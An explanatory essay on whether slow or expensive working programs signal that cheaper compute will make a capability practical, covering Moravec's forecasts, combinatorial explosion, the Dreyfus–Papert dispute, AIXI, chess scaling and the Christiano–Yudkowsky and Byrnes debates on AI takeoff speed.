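# Slow working prototypes as a signal that more compute will unlock a capability

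## The inference from a slow program to a coming capability

A slow working prototype is a computer program that already does a task correctly but is too slow or too expensive to use. Computers have been getting cheaper for as long as they have existed, so a forecaster who sees such a program may conclude that the capability is coming and needs only more compute, meaning the amount of calculation a program uses. This inference is attractive because it lets the forecaster calculate when enough compute will be affordable instead of guessing when someone will make a discovery.

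The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an example in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He listed what robot vision programs could do at different computer speeds, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, and following a road took 100 MIPS. He wrote that a program could find three-dimensional objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS, citing as evidence "bin-picking" programs that already did this in about an hour at 10 MIPS. Scientific American's *The Mechanical Manipulation of Randomly Oriented Parts* (1984) described such a system, in which a computer picked out an object at the top of a bin of mixed parts and directed a mechanical arm to grasp it.

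A program that takes an hour on a 10-MIPS computer would take 3.6 seconds on a 10,000-MIPS one, which is 1,000 times as fast. An hour per part is too slow for an assembly line, but 3.6 seconds might be fast enough, and nobody has to discover anything new to get from one to the other.

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the stereo vision programs of the early 1970s ran far too slowly on his laboratory's mainframe for real-time use. He took this to mean that the field lacked computing power, but his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theory. A slow program that works looks like evidence for Moravec's view, at least for the task in question.

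### How long the wait should be

Written out in steps, the inference runs:

1. A program does the whole task to the standard its users need.
2. It needs *S* times as much compute as a practical version could spend. Call *S* the slowdown factor.
3. The compute that users can afford grows *g*-fold each year, so after *t* years they can afford *g*^*t* times as much as now.
4. The program becomes practical when *g*^*t* = *S*, which happens after *t* = log *S* / log *g* years.

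For bin-picking, *S* is 1,000. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The last row of the table uses a much faster rate, which Roodman and Bye (2026) measured for the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* reports that the cost of a given AI test score fell 13-fold per year. That rate reflects better methods as well as better hardware.

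| Growth in affordable compute | Wait if *S* = 1,000 | Wait if *S* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Doubles every 18 months | 15 years | 30 years |
| Doubles every year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Cost falls 13-fold a year | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of *S*, so an error in *S* shifts it relatively little. If compute doubles yearly and the forecaster underestimates the slowdown factor tenfold, the date slips by only 3.3 years. Errors about growth matter more, because if the doubling time is twice as long as expected, the whole wait is too. Nobody can measure growth in advance. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, warns that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

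It is also easy to get *g* wrong, because *g* depends on the compute available to each program, which can stay flat while prices fall sharply. In *AI's Sudden Boil*, the text to one of his charts, Moravec writes that the cost of a computer used in AI research fell from millions of dollars in 1960 to a few thousand in 1990. Laboratories used the savings to buy more machines, and each program still had about 1 MIPS. For those thirty years *g* was about 1, so its logarithm was zero and the formula gives no finite wait. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled yearly and reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000, a thousandfold increase in ten years, as in the table.

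Spending can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's results, reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at the AI company Anthropic and threefold at its rival OpenAI. Five years of fourfold growth would make up for a 1,000-fold slowdown even if chips did not improve, but only for a buyer who can keep quadrupling its spending, which a factory choosing a bin-picking robot cannot do.

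The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the pace was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one any researcher could get. Moravec replied that supercomputers had mostly been out of AI researchers' reach, and that the exotic machines they did get were often disappointing. He had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays between the processors limited him to about 40 MIPS of useful work, only twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation. So *g* has to count the compute that the program can use, which may be a small part of the machine's rated capacity.

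People can still run a slow program while they wait for faster computers. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when postponing a single long calculation gets the result sooner. If speed doubles every 18 months, a job that takes *N* months on today's computer, started on a new computer after a delay of *s* months, finishes *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months from now. Delay helps only if *N* is more than about 26 months. A job of 41 months should wait a year and will then finish about three months early. By the same formula, a one-hour bin-picking run should start at once if only one answer is needed. Moravec's wait is for computers fast enough to let a robot run the program thousands of times in a shift.

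### Better methods, and two places to spend compute

The 2.7-year figure in the table belongs to a different claim from the 10 or 20 years. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate it from the other reasons language models get cheaper. They compared models that anyone may run, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a price reduction of about threefold a year.

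The old bin-picking program speeds up only with the hardware, unless somebody rewrites or replaces it. A forecaster who uses the 13-fold rate is predicting that some program will do the task with little compute, and is relying on continued research to supply that program. That may be a reasonable bet in a field with a steady record of such improvements, but it is still a bet on new ideas, which the simple inference was meant to avoid. A rate measured on language models also may not hold for robot vision.

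In Moravec's own examples, capability rose with compute, as he said, but usually through a new program rather than the old one running faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs that learned unusual typestyles from examples took over. Speech recognition changed in the same way. Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, handled a vocabulary of several thousand words with word detectors shaped by hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

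Programs that learn need compute at two stages. Developers use training compute once, to build the learned model, and users need inference compute each time they run the finished system on a task. Moravec saw the benefit of separating the two, since a factory computer, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, could do the learning, and each robot would get a copy of the result. A capability can therefore come into use even if training is very expensive, because one organisation can pay for it and spread the cost over every copy, whereas a high inference cost recurs with every task.

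The slowdown factor in the formula normally refers to inference, and extra inference does not always make up for missing training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. The earlier model was not a slow prototype for such a task, because it had no slowdown factor to measure.

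Training methods improve too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

### What people call a prototype

Everything so far depends on step 1, that the program does the whole task. People also use the word "prototype" for several weaker things, and the example of a delivery van with forty stops is enough to distinguish them.

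Suppose the dispatcher has a program that finds the best order for all forty stops, but the van leaves at seven and the answer comes at noon the next day. That program is a *full-task prototype*. The dispatcher can measure its slowdown factor by dividing the running time by the time available.

A program that finds the best order for eight stops in a few seconds but has never finished a list of forty is a *small-case demonstration*. We can't work out a slowdown factor for forty stops from its running time on eight unless we know how the work grows with the number of stops. Its speed may still make it look more impressive than the full-task prototype.

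The dispatcher could also write down a procedure that checks every possible order of the stops and keeps the shortest. This is an *in-principle method*, meaning that it would be correct given unlimited compute but has never done the job at full size. In this case, we can at least calculate the work. Because of combinatorial explosion, forty stops have about 8 × 10^47 possible orders, more than any plausible growth in compute would let us check.

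The last example is a hypothetical program that has learned from drivers' past routes and instantly gives a route 15% longer than the best one. When its developers rebuild it with ten times the training compute, its route is 10% too long. A *weak early version* like this falls below the required standard but improves as its developers build it with more compute. Running the existing copy on a faster computer would not shorten its routes. The evidence is the scaling curve, the plot of measured performance against compute, which the forecaster has to extend beyond the systems already built.

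Some real cases are hard to classify. The Stanford Cart was a mobile robot whose control program dates from 1974 to 1979. According to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, it paused to look and compute for about ten minutes per metre of travel, so it sounds like a full-task prototype of a robot that can cross a room. But it also lost track of its position about every 20 metres. If the same program ran 1,000 times faster, the Cart would cover a metre in 0.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace, and get lost every twelve seconds. Perhaps the extra compute could have been used to track more than the hundred or so visual features that the program followed, and that might have fixed the problem. But that would be a claim about how reliability scales with compute, and one slow robot provides only one data point.

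The standard measure of playing strength in games is the Elo rating, which was devised for chess and in which only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. Equal players score 50% each, a 200-point lead means about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. A program rated 400 points below the champion would therefore score about 9% against it, but that score alone isn't enough to tell how much more compute the program needs. If tests showed that each doubling of compute added 50 points, the gap would be eight doublings, or a factor of 256, and the waiting-time formula would apply again as long as each doubling kept adding 50 points.

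### Forecasts with no program behind them

Moravec's paper is better known for a different calculation, which is easy to confuse with this one. He estimated that the human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for overall human performance. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from estimates of the brain's processing power and treated creating the software as a further question.

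Moravec's calculation starts from a working program, but that program only detects edges and motion. For everything beyond that, *S* is the compute needed by a program nobody had written. Anders Sandberg, another commentator in the exchange with Hanson, counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. By the formula, that difference shifts the forecast by less than seven years if compute doubles yearly, but the forecasts moved by more than that. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the 1970s, Moravec had put the gap at a factor of one million and thought it could be closed in ten years.

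Moravec later described how his predicted dates had moved back. His estimate of the brain's power rose from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, and the computer he had in mind changed from an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars to a $1,000 personal computer. He had charted transistor prices falling a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, the higher estimate accounts for ten years of delay and the smaller budget for more than thirty. Most of the delay therefore came from his assumption about how much people would spend, and the same error can make a forecast from a working program just as wrong.

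Hanson's deeper objection was to Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec had drawn on chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems that they believed were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, progress in Moravec's fields was no guide to progress in theirs. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as enormous knowledge. His answer gives a reason to think compute is necessary, but it doesn't address Hanson's question of why compute would be enough.

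In the same exchange, Moravec offered a small model in which computers start at 100 MIPS, human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and costs halve every year, so human-level AI arrives in year 20. Concentrating the money on ten researchers with a $10 million machine each moves the date up to year 14, *if* those ten can make all the necessary discoveries. Hanson pointed out that the model had no term for the number of discoveries needed. Without one, and if any number of researchers could work in parallel without loss, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough. That plan is absurd for building a mind but nearly sensible for the bin-picking program, which its owners could set aside for ten years and then run.

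## When more compute can and cannot rescue a slow program

Waiting ten years for a faster computer could work for the bin-picking program because its job would not grow in the meantime. But many of the programs that encouraged early AI researchers did only a small version of the job people wanted done. Whether faster computers would let them do the full-sized job depended on how quickly the amount of computation grew as the problem got bigger.

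### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Let *n* be the size of the problem, such as the number of stops on a delivery route or the number of moves a chess program looks ahead. Suppose *n* is the largest size a program can handle in the time available, and its users then get a computer 1,000 times as fast.

| Work grows as | Example | What the faster computer buys |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Reading through a list of *n* names | A list 1,000 times as long |
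| *n*³ | Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the schoolbook method | Tables 10 times as wide |
| 2^*n* | Trying every possible selection from *n* items | About 10 more items |
| 7^*n* | Following every line of play *n* moves ahead in checkers | 3 or 4 more moves |
| 30^*n* | The same in chess | 2 more moves |
| *n*! | Trying every order of 40 stops | 1 more stop |

The figures for the two games come from *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), in which the mathematician Seymour Papert took 7 and 30 as plausible averages for the number of legal moves in a position.

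When the work doubles with each extra item, a 1,024-fold speed-up lets the program handle only ten more items in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. If affordable compute doubles every year, the program gains one item a year, going from 30 items to 31, for example.

If the delivery van's program works by trying every order, its eight-stop demonstration is therefore nearly useless for forecasting when it will handle forty. Forty stops have about 2 × 10^43 times as many orders as eight, so by the waiting-time formula, computing power would have to double every year for 144 years to make up the difference. But how fast the work grows depends on the method as well as the problem. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that builds the best route out of the best partial routes, so that the work grows roughly as *n*² × 2^*n*. With this method, forty stops take about 10^11 times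 as much work as eight, or 37 years of doubling. Later programs added many shortcuts, and in 2006 one of them found the shortest tour through 85,900 points. In the worst cases, the work still grows exponentially with every known method, but the cases people need to solve are often much easier.

A full-task prototype avoids this problem. If the van always has forty stops and the program already finds the best order by noon the next day, it doesn't matter that a forty-first stop would multiply the work by forty-one.

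### Early programs that did not scale up

By 1965 researchers had programs that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. That year J. A. Robinson published the resolution method, which proves theorems by repeatedly applying a single rule. A resolution prover assumes the opposite of what it has to prove, then keeps combining pairs of statements and adding the results to its pool until it reaches a contradiction. Without guidance about which pairs are worth combining, it has more pairs to try with every extra fact and every useless result. Researchers soon found that they could not prove theorems involving more than a few dozen facts.

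Before computer scientists had a theory of how work grows with problem size, many of them mistakenly thought that larger problems would need only faster hardware and more memory. The mistake was understandable because their theorem provers were correct and had succeeded on real examples, and the visible problem was that they ran out of time.

R. M. Friedberg's experiments in machine evolution, which he began publishing in 1958, made almost no progress in thousands of hours of computer time. He made small random changes to a computer program and kept the ones that seemed to help. Some series of small changes must lead from any program to a good one, but it is hard to find among so many possible programs. Each extra bit of length doubles their number, and there are about 10^30 possible programs of only 100 bits.

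In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge hydrodynamicist, to survey artificial intelligence. McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. In his survey, published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In theorem proving, he wrote, it had the effect of "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

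Lighthill's most interesting case is Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which worked, but slowly. It carried on a typed conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table top, and moved them on request. Lighthill reported that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for slow conversation on this one subject. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent conversation about more subjects, although someone applying the simple inference might have expected faster computers to bring first quicker conversation and then a wider range. SHRDLU resolved ambiguous sentences with theorem-proving techniques, which were practical only because the program needed so little knowledge.

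He was right about SHRDLU, which nobody turned into a general conversationalist by running it on faster machines. He was less reliable about tasks than about methods. He thought handwriting recognition was completely out of reach, and that machines could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, like the ten digits. Twenty years later Sphinx II handled several thousand words. It needed faster hardware, but it also used statistical word models and search methods whose computation grew far more slowly than the number of possible sentences.

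Lighthill praised one program that had avoided the combinatorial explosion. DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from the masses of its fragments. Its first version generated every structure consistent with the chemical formula, which was hopeless for molecules of even moderate size. Its builders then asked chemists how they solved the problem, and added their rules for spotting familiar groups of atoms, which eliminated most of the candidates in advance. A forecaster who had timed the first version and waited for faster hardware would have missed that the program needed chemical knowledge instead.

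### The first step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, called this sort of optimism the first step fallacy. It is the mistake of taking a limited early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who made the fallacy central to his criticism of AI, later compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing.

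In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Translation was the most expensive example. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years trying to get from there to good translation. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel, who said the problems solved at the start were "many but just the simplest ones".

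The same thing happened in chess. A program written at Los Alamos in 1956 beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A year later he and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that computers could prove important theorems and compose serious music after "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Dreyfus reported that their own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

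Researchers tend to begin with cases that their method can handle, so those cases are a biased sample of the task, and the remaining ones may need something the program lacks entirely. Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen and concludes that the pen is a playpen. A mechanical dictionary contains no such knowledge. A computer a million times as fast would only produce the wrong word sooner, so the formula doesn't apply, because there is no slowdown factor to put into it.

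This counts heavily against a demonstration on small cases, unless someone can show that the hard cases resemble the easy ones. A full-task prototype is unaffected because it already completes the whole task, even if slowly.

### Papert's reply

Papert, who was also at MIT, wrote a scathing reply to Dreyfus. He complained, among other things, that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Even if the tasks had been beyond those machines, Papert argued, Dreyfus had not considered whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

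By Papert's figures, a millionfold increase in compute lets a program that follows every line of play look only a few moves further ahead, but that can be enough to reach a fixed target. The gain is four moves in chess, with 30 legal moves per position, and seven in checkers. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, and Papert pointed out that this was absurd. At seven moves per position, there are 8 × 10^16 lines to examine, which would take about 2,500 years at one per microsecond, or 22 hours on a computer a million times as fast.

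Papert also defended a slow prototype. Dreyfus had noted that an experimental robot took minutes to pick up a block, and he thought this was a bad sign for anything a robot had to do in real time. Papert answered that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made the programs easy to write and change. He said that slightly different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second, and that the time had already fallen tenfold while Dreyfus's paper was in press. This is the inference at its strongest, because the block was the right size, the arm did pick it up, and the engineers knew which component caused the delay and what they could replace it with.

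Dreyfus's own forecasts did badly. He had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play one by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested, fairly, that his statement had been about the programs of the time. But he had also predicted that significant progress in some activities, chess among them, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", more like brains. Digital computers have since proved that prediction wrong, including IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997.

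According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs reached the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to become superhuman. The first step was a poor guide to how long the rest would take, as Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had warned, but that did not mean the rest was out of reach.

Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how critics of present-day AI cite Dreyfus as someone who predicted its difficulties in 1965. Translation is an awkward example for them because digital computers now do it well. It also doesn't support the expectation that faster hardware would let the mechanical dictionary translate well, since the programs that succeeded learned from enormous amounts of text.

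Papert sorted the obstacles to AI into four kinds of barrier. Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers are gaps in what people know. Economic barriers keep people from paying for a large enough program or memory, and People barriers are shortages of talent. Cheaper compute lowers only the Economic barriers. Anyone who predicts from a slow prototype that more compute will unlock a capability is claiming that the prototype has already got past the other three.

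### Methods that are correct but never finish

An in-principle method seems to have got past the theory barrier, since its designer knows exactly what to compute. A chess program of this kind would follow every line of play to the end of the game, mark each ending as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move. A common estimate in the 1960s was that chess has 10^120 such lines. A machine that checked 10^18 lines a second would get through about 3 × 10^25 in a year. By the waiting-time formula, its speed would have to double every year for another 314 years before it could check them all within a year.

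The formula gives a wait of only 314 years because it takes the logarithm of *S* and assumes that growth never stops. By the end of that time, each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have to check 10^40 lines of chess a year.

Papert warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that perfect play is impossible because exhaustive search fails. Somebody may find a shorter method, as Jonathan Schaeffer's group did for checkers when it proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof took only about 10^14 calculations because most positions cannot affect the result. A compute estimate based on the number of positions would have been about five million times too high.

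AIXI extends exhaustive search from games to everything. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, for any task in which the agent receives observations and rewards. It has three parts:

1. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each remaining program of length *l* bits a weight of 2^(−*l*), so that simpler explanations count for more.
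3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights, assuming that it will choose in the same way later.

Even near-infinite computation would not be enough to run AIXI, although *i dream of aixi*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a relatively simple brute-force algorithm that such computation would make available. To find the programs that fit its observations, AIXI would have to determine which programs run forever without giving an answer, and no algorithm can do that in every case. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits running for up to *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps for each action. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is about 10^301.

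Researchers have built small programs on the same plan as AIXI, and one of them, MC-AIXI, learned to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. This does not make it a slow prototype of general intelligence, because it uses a much simpler predictor instead of searching over all programs. The predictor relies on the most recent observations and is bad at connecting events with a lot of noise between them. More compute makes MC-AIXI a better program of that kind, but does not necessarily bring it closer to AIXI.

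### Were home chess programs superhuman but slow in 1997?

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) set off an argument about whether "superhuman but slow" means anything. One commenter claimed that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does the task far faster than humans. Erdil's counterexample was the chess programs of 1997, which had Elo ratings of about 2400 to 2500 on ordinary home computers, short of the best humans. He argued that they would have played at the top human level if given orders of magnitude more thinking time than their opponents. He also thought the claim was a tautology, because people only say that AI can do a task once it beats the best humans.

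A critic replied that extra time had historically helped humans more than programs. In correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move, strong humans picked out the important lines and followed them far deeper than programs could, while the programs spent their time on an ever-widening tree of possibilities. The critic also doubted that a home computer with 16 megabytes of memory could use that much time.

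Another participant noticed that Erdil was giving extra time only to the program, while the critic was giving it to both players. On Erdil's terms, this participant added, chess programs had been superhuman but slow ever since somebody wrote down a valid tree search, and so had general intelligence since somebody wrote down AIXI. The participant looked for an interesting version of the question but kept finding trivial ones. For example, machines are now fast at every skill they had mastered slowly more than twenty years ago, but that is because hardware has become faster.

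Erdil's comparison is the relevant one for a forecaster. Under tournament rules, a home computer 1,000 times as fast plays as the old one would have with 1,000 times as long to think, while its human opponent gets no extra time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of thinking time adds 50 Elo points to a program and 80 to a human. With each doubling, the program falls another 30 points behind if both get more time, but if only the program does, it gains 50 points and eventually wins. The forecast could therefore hold even if the critic is right about correspondence chess.

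The inference becomes trivial if "enough time" has no limit, because every method that works in principle then qualifies. Saying that a program needs 100 times as long is very different from saying that it needs 10^100 times as long. Erdil accepted that the old programs for the board game Go had been superhuman but slow in the same sense, though he thought they needed far less compute than naive tree search would. He also suggested that his opponent's claim would not be a tautology if it meant that the compute a program needs to match top humans drops steeply around the time it reaches their level. Testing this requires giving a program 10, 100 and 1,000 times as long and recording how much better it plays.

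### What a prototype has to show

These cases suggest five conditions for inferring that more compute will make a slow program practical.

1. The program does the same task at full size. SHRDLU's table top and six-by-six chess both fail this condition.
2. Somebody has checked that the answers are right.
3. Somebody has measured how results change with compute, over a range wide enough to be worth extending. For a program that always gives the same answer, a single timing will do. A chess program plays better the longer it runs, so it needs a scaling curve, and the curve may flatten.
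4. Compute is what the program is short of.
5. Compute can still grow by the required factor, at a price that users will pay. Exhaustive chess search fails here.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people can't test a slow program often. Papert was almost certain that the early chess programs were full of bugs, since they had played so few games. Suppose a bin-picking program takes an hour per part and succeeds in all 20 of its trials. A program that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that. If it ran thousands of times a shift, it would drop hundreds of parts.

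The scarce input is often something other than processor time. The Held–Karp method makes a forty-stop route look feasible, but its standard form has to store more than 10^13 partial results, so it may run out of memory long before it runs out of time. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer, had to learn from recordings of people speaking, which no processor could have supplied.

Some programs also consist largely of steps that must run one after another. Much of the recent growth in compute has come from using more processors at once, which doesn't speed up such steps. If they take up a twentieth of a program's running time, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Erdil estimated that a model with about 100 layers needs some 200 large multiplications in a row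 for each token, and that each took at least 100 microseconds on the chips of early 2024. At that rate, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 50 tokens a second. Buying more of the same chips would let the model serve more people, but it wouldn't make a single long answer arrive sooner. Chips with shorter delays could, so a forecaster would have to ask whether anybody was making them.

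### Why remembered cases mislead

How much a slow prototype should raise a forecaster's confidence depends partly on how often earlier slow prototypes led to useful capabilities, and people remember the successes better than the failures. The following numbers are invented to show how much difference this bias can make.

Imagine 1,000 capabilities that people once hoped computers would acquire. Within twenty years, 300 of them became practical and 700 did not. Some kind of slow program had appeared early for 60% of the capabilities that became practical and 40% of those that did not. People remember all the early programs for the capabilities that became practical, but only one in ten of the other early programs.

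| | Became practical | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All capabilities | 300 | 700 |
| Had a slow program early on | 180 | 280 |
| Had one that people still remember | 180 | 28 |

Before looking for a prototype, a forecaster should give a new capability a 30% chance of becoming practical in twenty years. Finding one should raise that to 180 / (180 + 280), or 39%, because it multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 60% / 40%, or 1.5. A forecaster who relies on remembered cases counts only 28 of the 280 disappointments and so calculates 180 / (180 + 28), or 87%. This makes the likelihood ratio look like 15.

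A ratio of 15 is possible without any forgetting if the forecaster is stricter about which programs count. Suppose 30% of the capabilities that became practical had an early program that met all five conditions, and only 2% of the others did. Finding such a program would then justify the 87%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, which would require a list of slow programs drawn up before their outcomes were known. The surveys by Lighthill and Dreyfus come fairly close, although both men tended to dwell on the failures.

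## Whether a capability must appear in slow or expensive form first

The lack of a slow program for a capability is reassuring if every capability has to go through a slow or expensive stage before it becomes practical, because people would get some warning. In the invented figures above, 120 of the 300 capabilities that became practical had no slow program early on, and 420 of the 700 that did not become practical also had none. With those figures, finding no slow program lowers the chance of a practical one within twenty years only from 30% to 22%. If all 300 had gone through a slow stage early on, finding none would lower the chance to zero.

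People have mostly argued about this as part of a larger dispute about "takeoff", the transition from AI about as capable as people to far more capable AI.

### Someone will pay for the worse version

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that capabilities go through an expensive early stage in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the essay section by section and disagreed with nearly all of it. The two then argued about it by text message for several hours (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

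Christiano's argument is mainly about money. If somebody can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because the earlier investor would get six months of enormous profits. Christiano also expected designers to accept higher cost and lower speed to make a system more general, so the first general systems should be poor value in other ways. In the debate he said that people can initially do almost any task with lots of compute, and with less as technology improves. He suggested measuring progress by how fast the required compute falls.

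Christiano allowed for jumps in fields where few people were trying. He thought AlphaGo had improved so sharply on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers, and he expected AI in general to attract far too much investment for that to happen again. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, especially where many people have already looked. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

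Christiano wrote in his essay that he thought researchers could already build AIs that would learn to do anything, given enough time, but that nobody did because they would be really slow. If he was right, a slow version can be possible for years before anyone builds it, so a missing prototype is not very reassuring. The argument from profit gives reason to expect an expensive version only once somebody would gain by paying for it. A program that does a $100 job for $10,000 has no customers, although a researcher might still build it to show that it can be done.

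### Prototypes that do not fly

Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but denied that they do a proportionate share of what the finished invention does. He wrote that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but not "prototypes that flew but 80% slower".

His other main example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. Each generation of neutrons in a pile is larger or smaller than the last by a constant factor. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 1.001 increases the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 0.999 reduces it about 22,000-fold. A pile with a factor just below 1 is therefore not a slow version of a working reactor, and running it for longer does not help. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

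Yudkowsky also doubted that the intermediate versions would earn much. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little when getting permission to sell it takes years. If regulation blocks most modest improvements, nobody earns Christiano's six months of profit, so nobody has a reason to pay for the worse version. He would not be surprised if a few people had a "weird powerful prototype" whose predecessors had never been useful enough for companies to adopt.

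Some AI systems fail completely until somebody adds one missing technique. Yudkowsky gave the example of batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a neural network to make training more stable. Christiano replied that this kind of failure happens all the time in individual projects but not in the best systems in a field, whose builders have already found the easy improvements.

The reactor shows that a slow version need not come before a threshold. The Flyer is a weaker example. The Wright brothers crossed the threshold suddenly, but their first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 37 metres, and they needed years of further work to make a practical aeroplane. Christiano could accept a threshold like that, because it left time between the first success and a useful machine.

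### A new method on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that there might be almost no period when superintelligence exists only in a slow or expensive form. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks language models will never lead to it, and he expects somebody to discover a different learning algorithm, more like the brain's. The human brain shows that such an algorithm exists. People used the same brain to invent farming and rockets, yet its algorithm has to be fairly simple, since its design fits in our genome.

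Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and could also train it. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4, probably mostly in that year, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do a thousandth of that, 2 × 10^22 operations, in 23 days at their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each. Many thousands of organisations could afford this. If Byrnes is right, there is already a large *hardware overhang*, meaning enough compute for the capability exists before anyone has the method to use it.

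He expects little warning from weaker versions because they would have to compete with language models, which can already do a great deal. The new method would look like a minor research topic until it was nearly finished. He thinks getting from its first impressive result to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work, over at most about two years. A single training run might even reach both. He also doesn't expect a slow stage that outsiders would notice, because researchers would speed up the algorithm while it was still obscure rather than wait a year for an experiment that a few months of programming could shorten.

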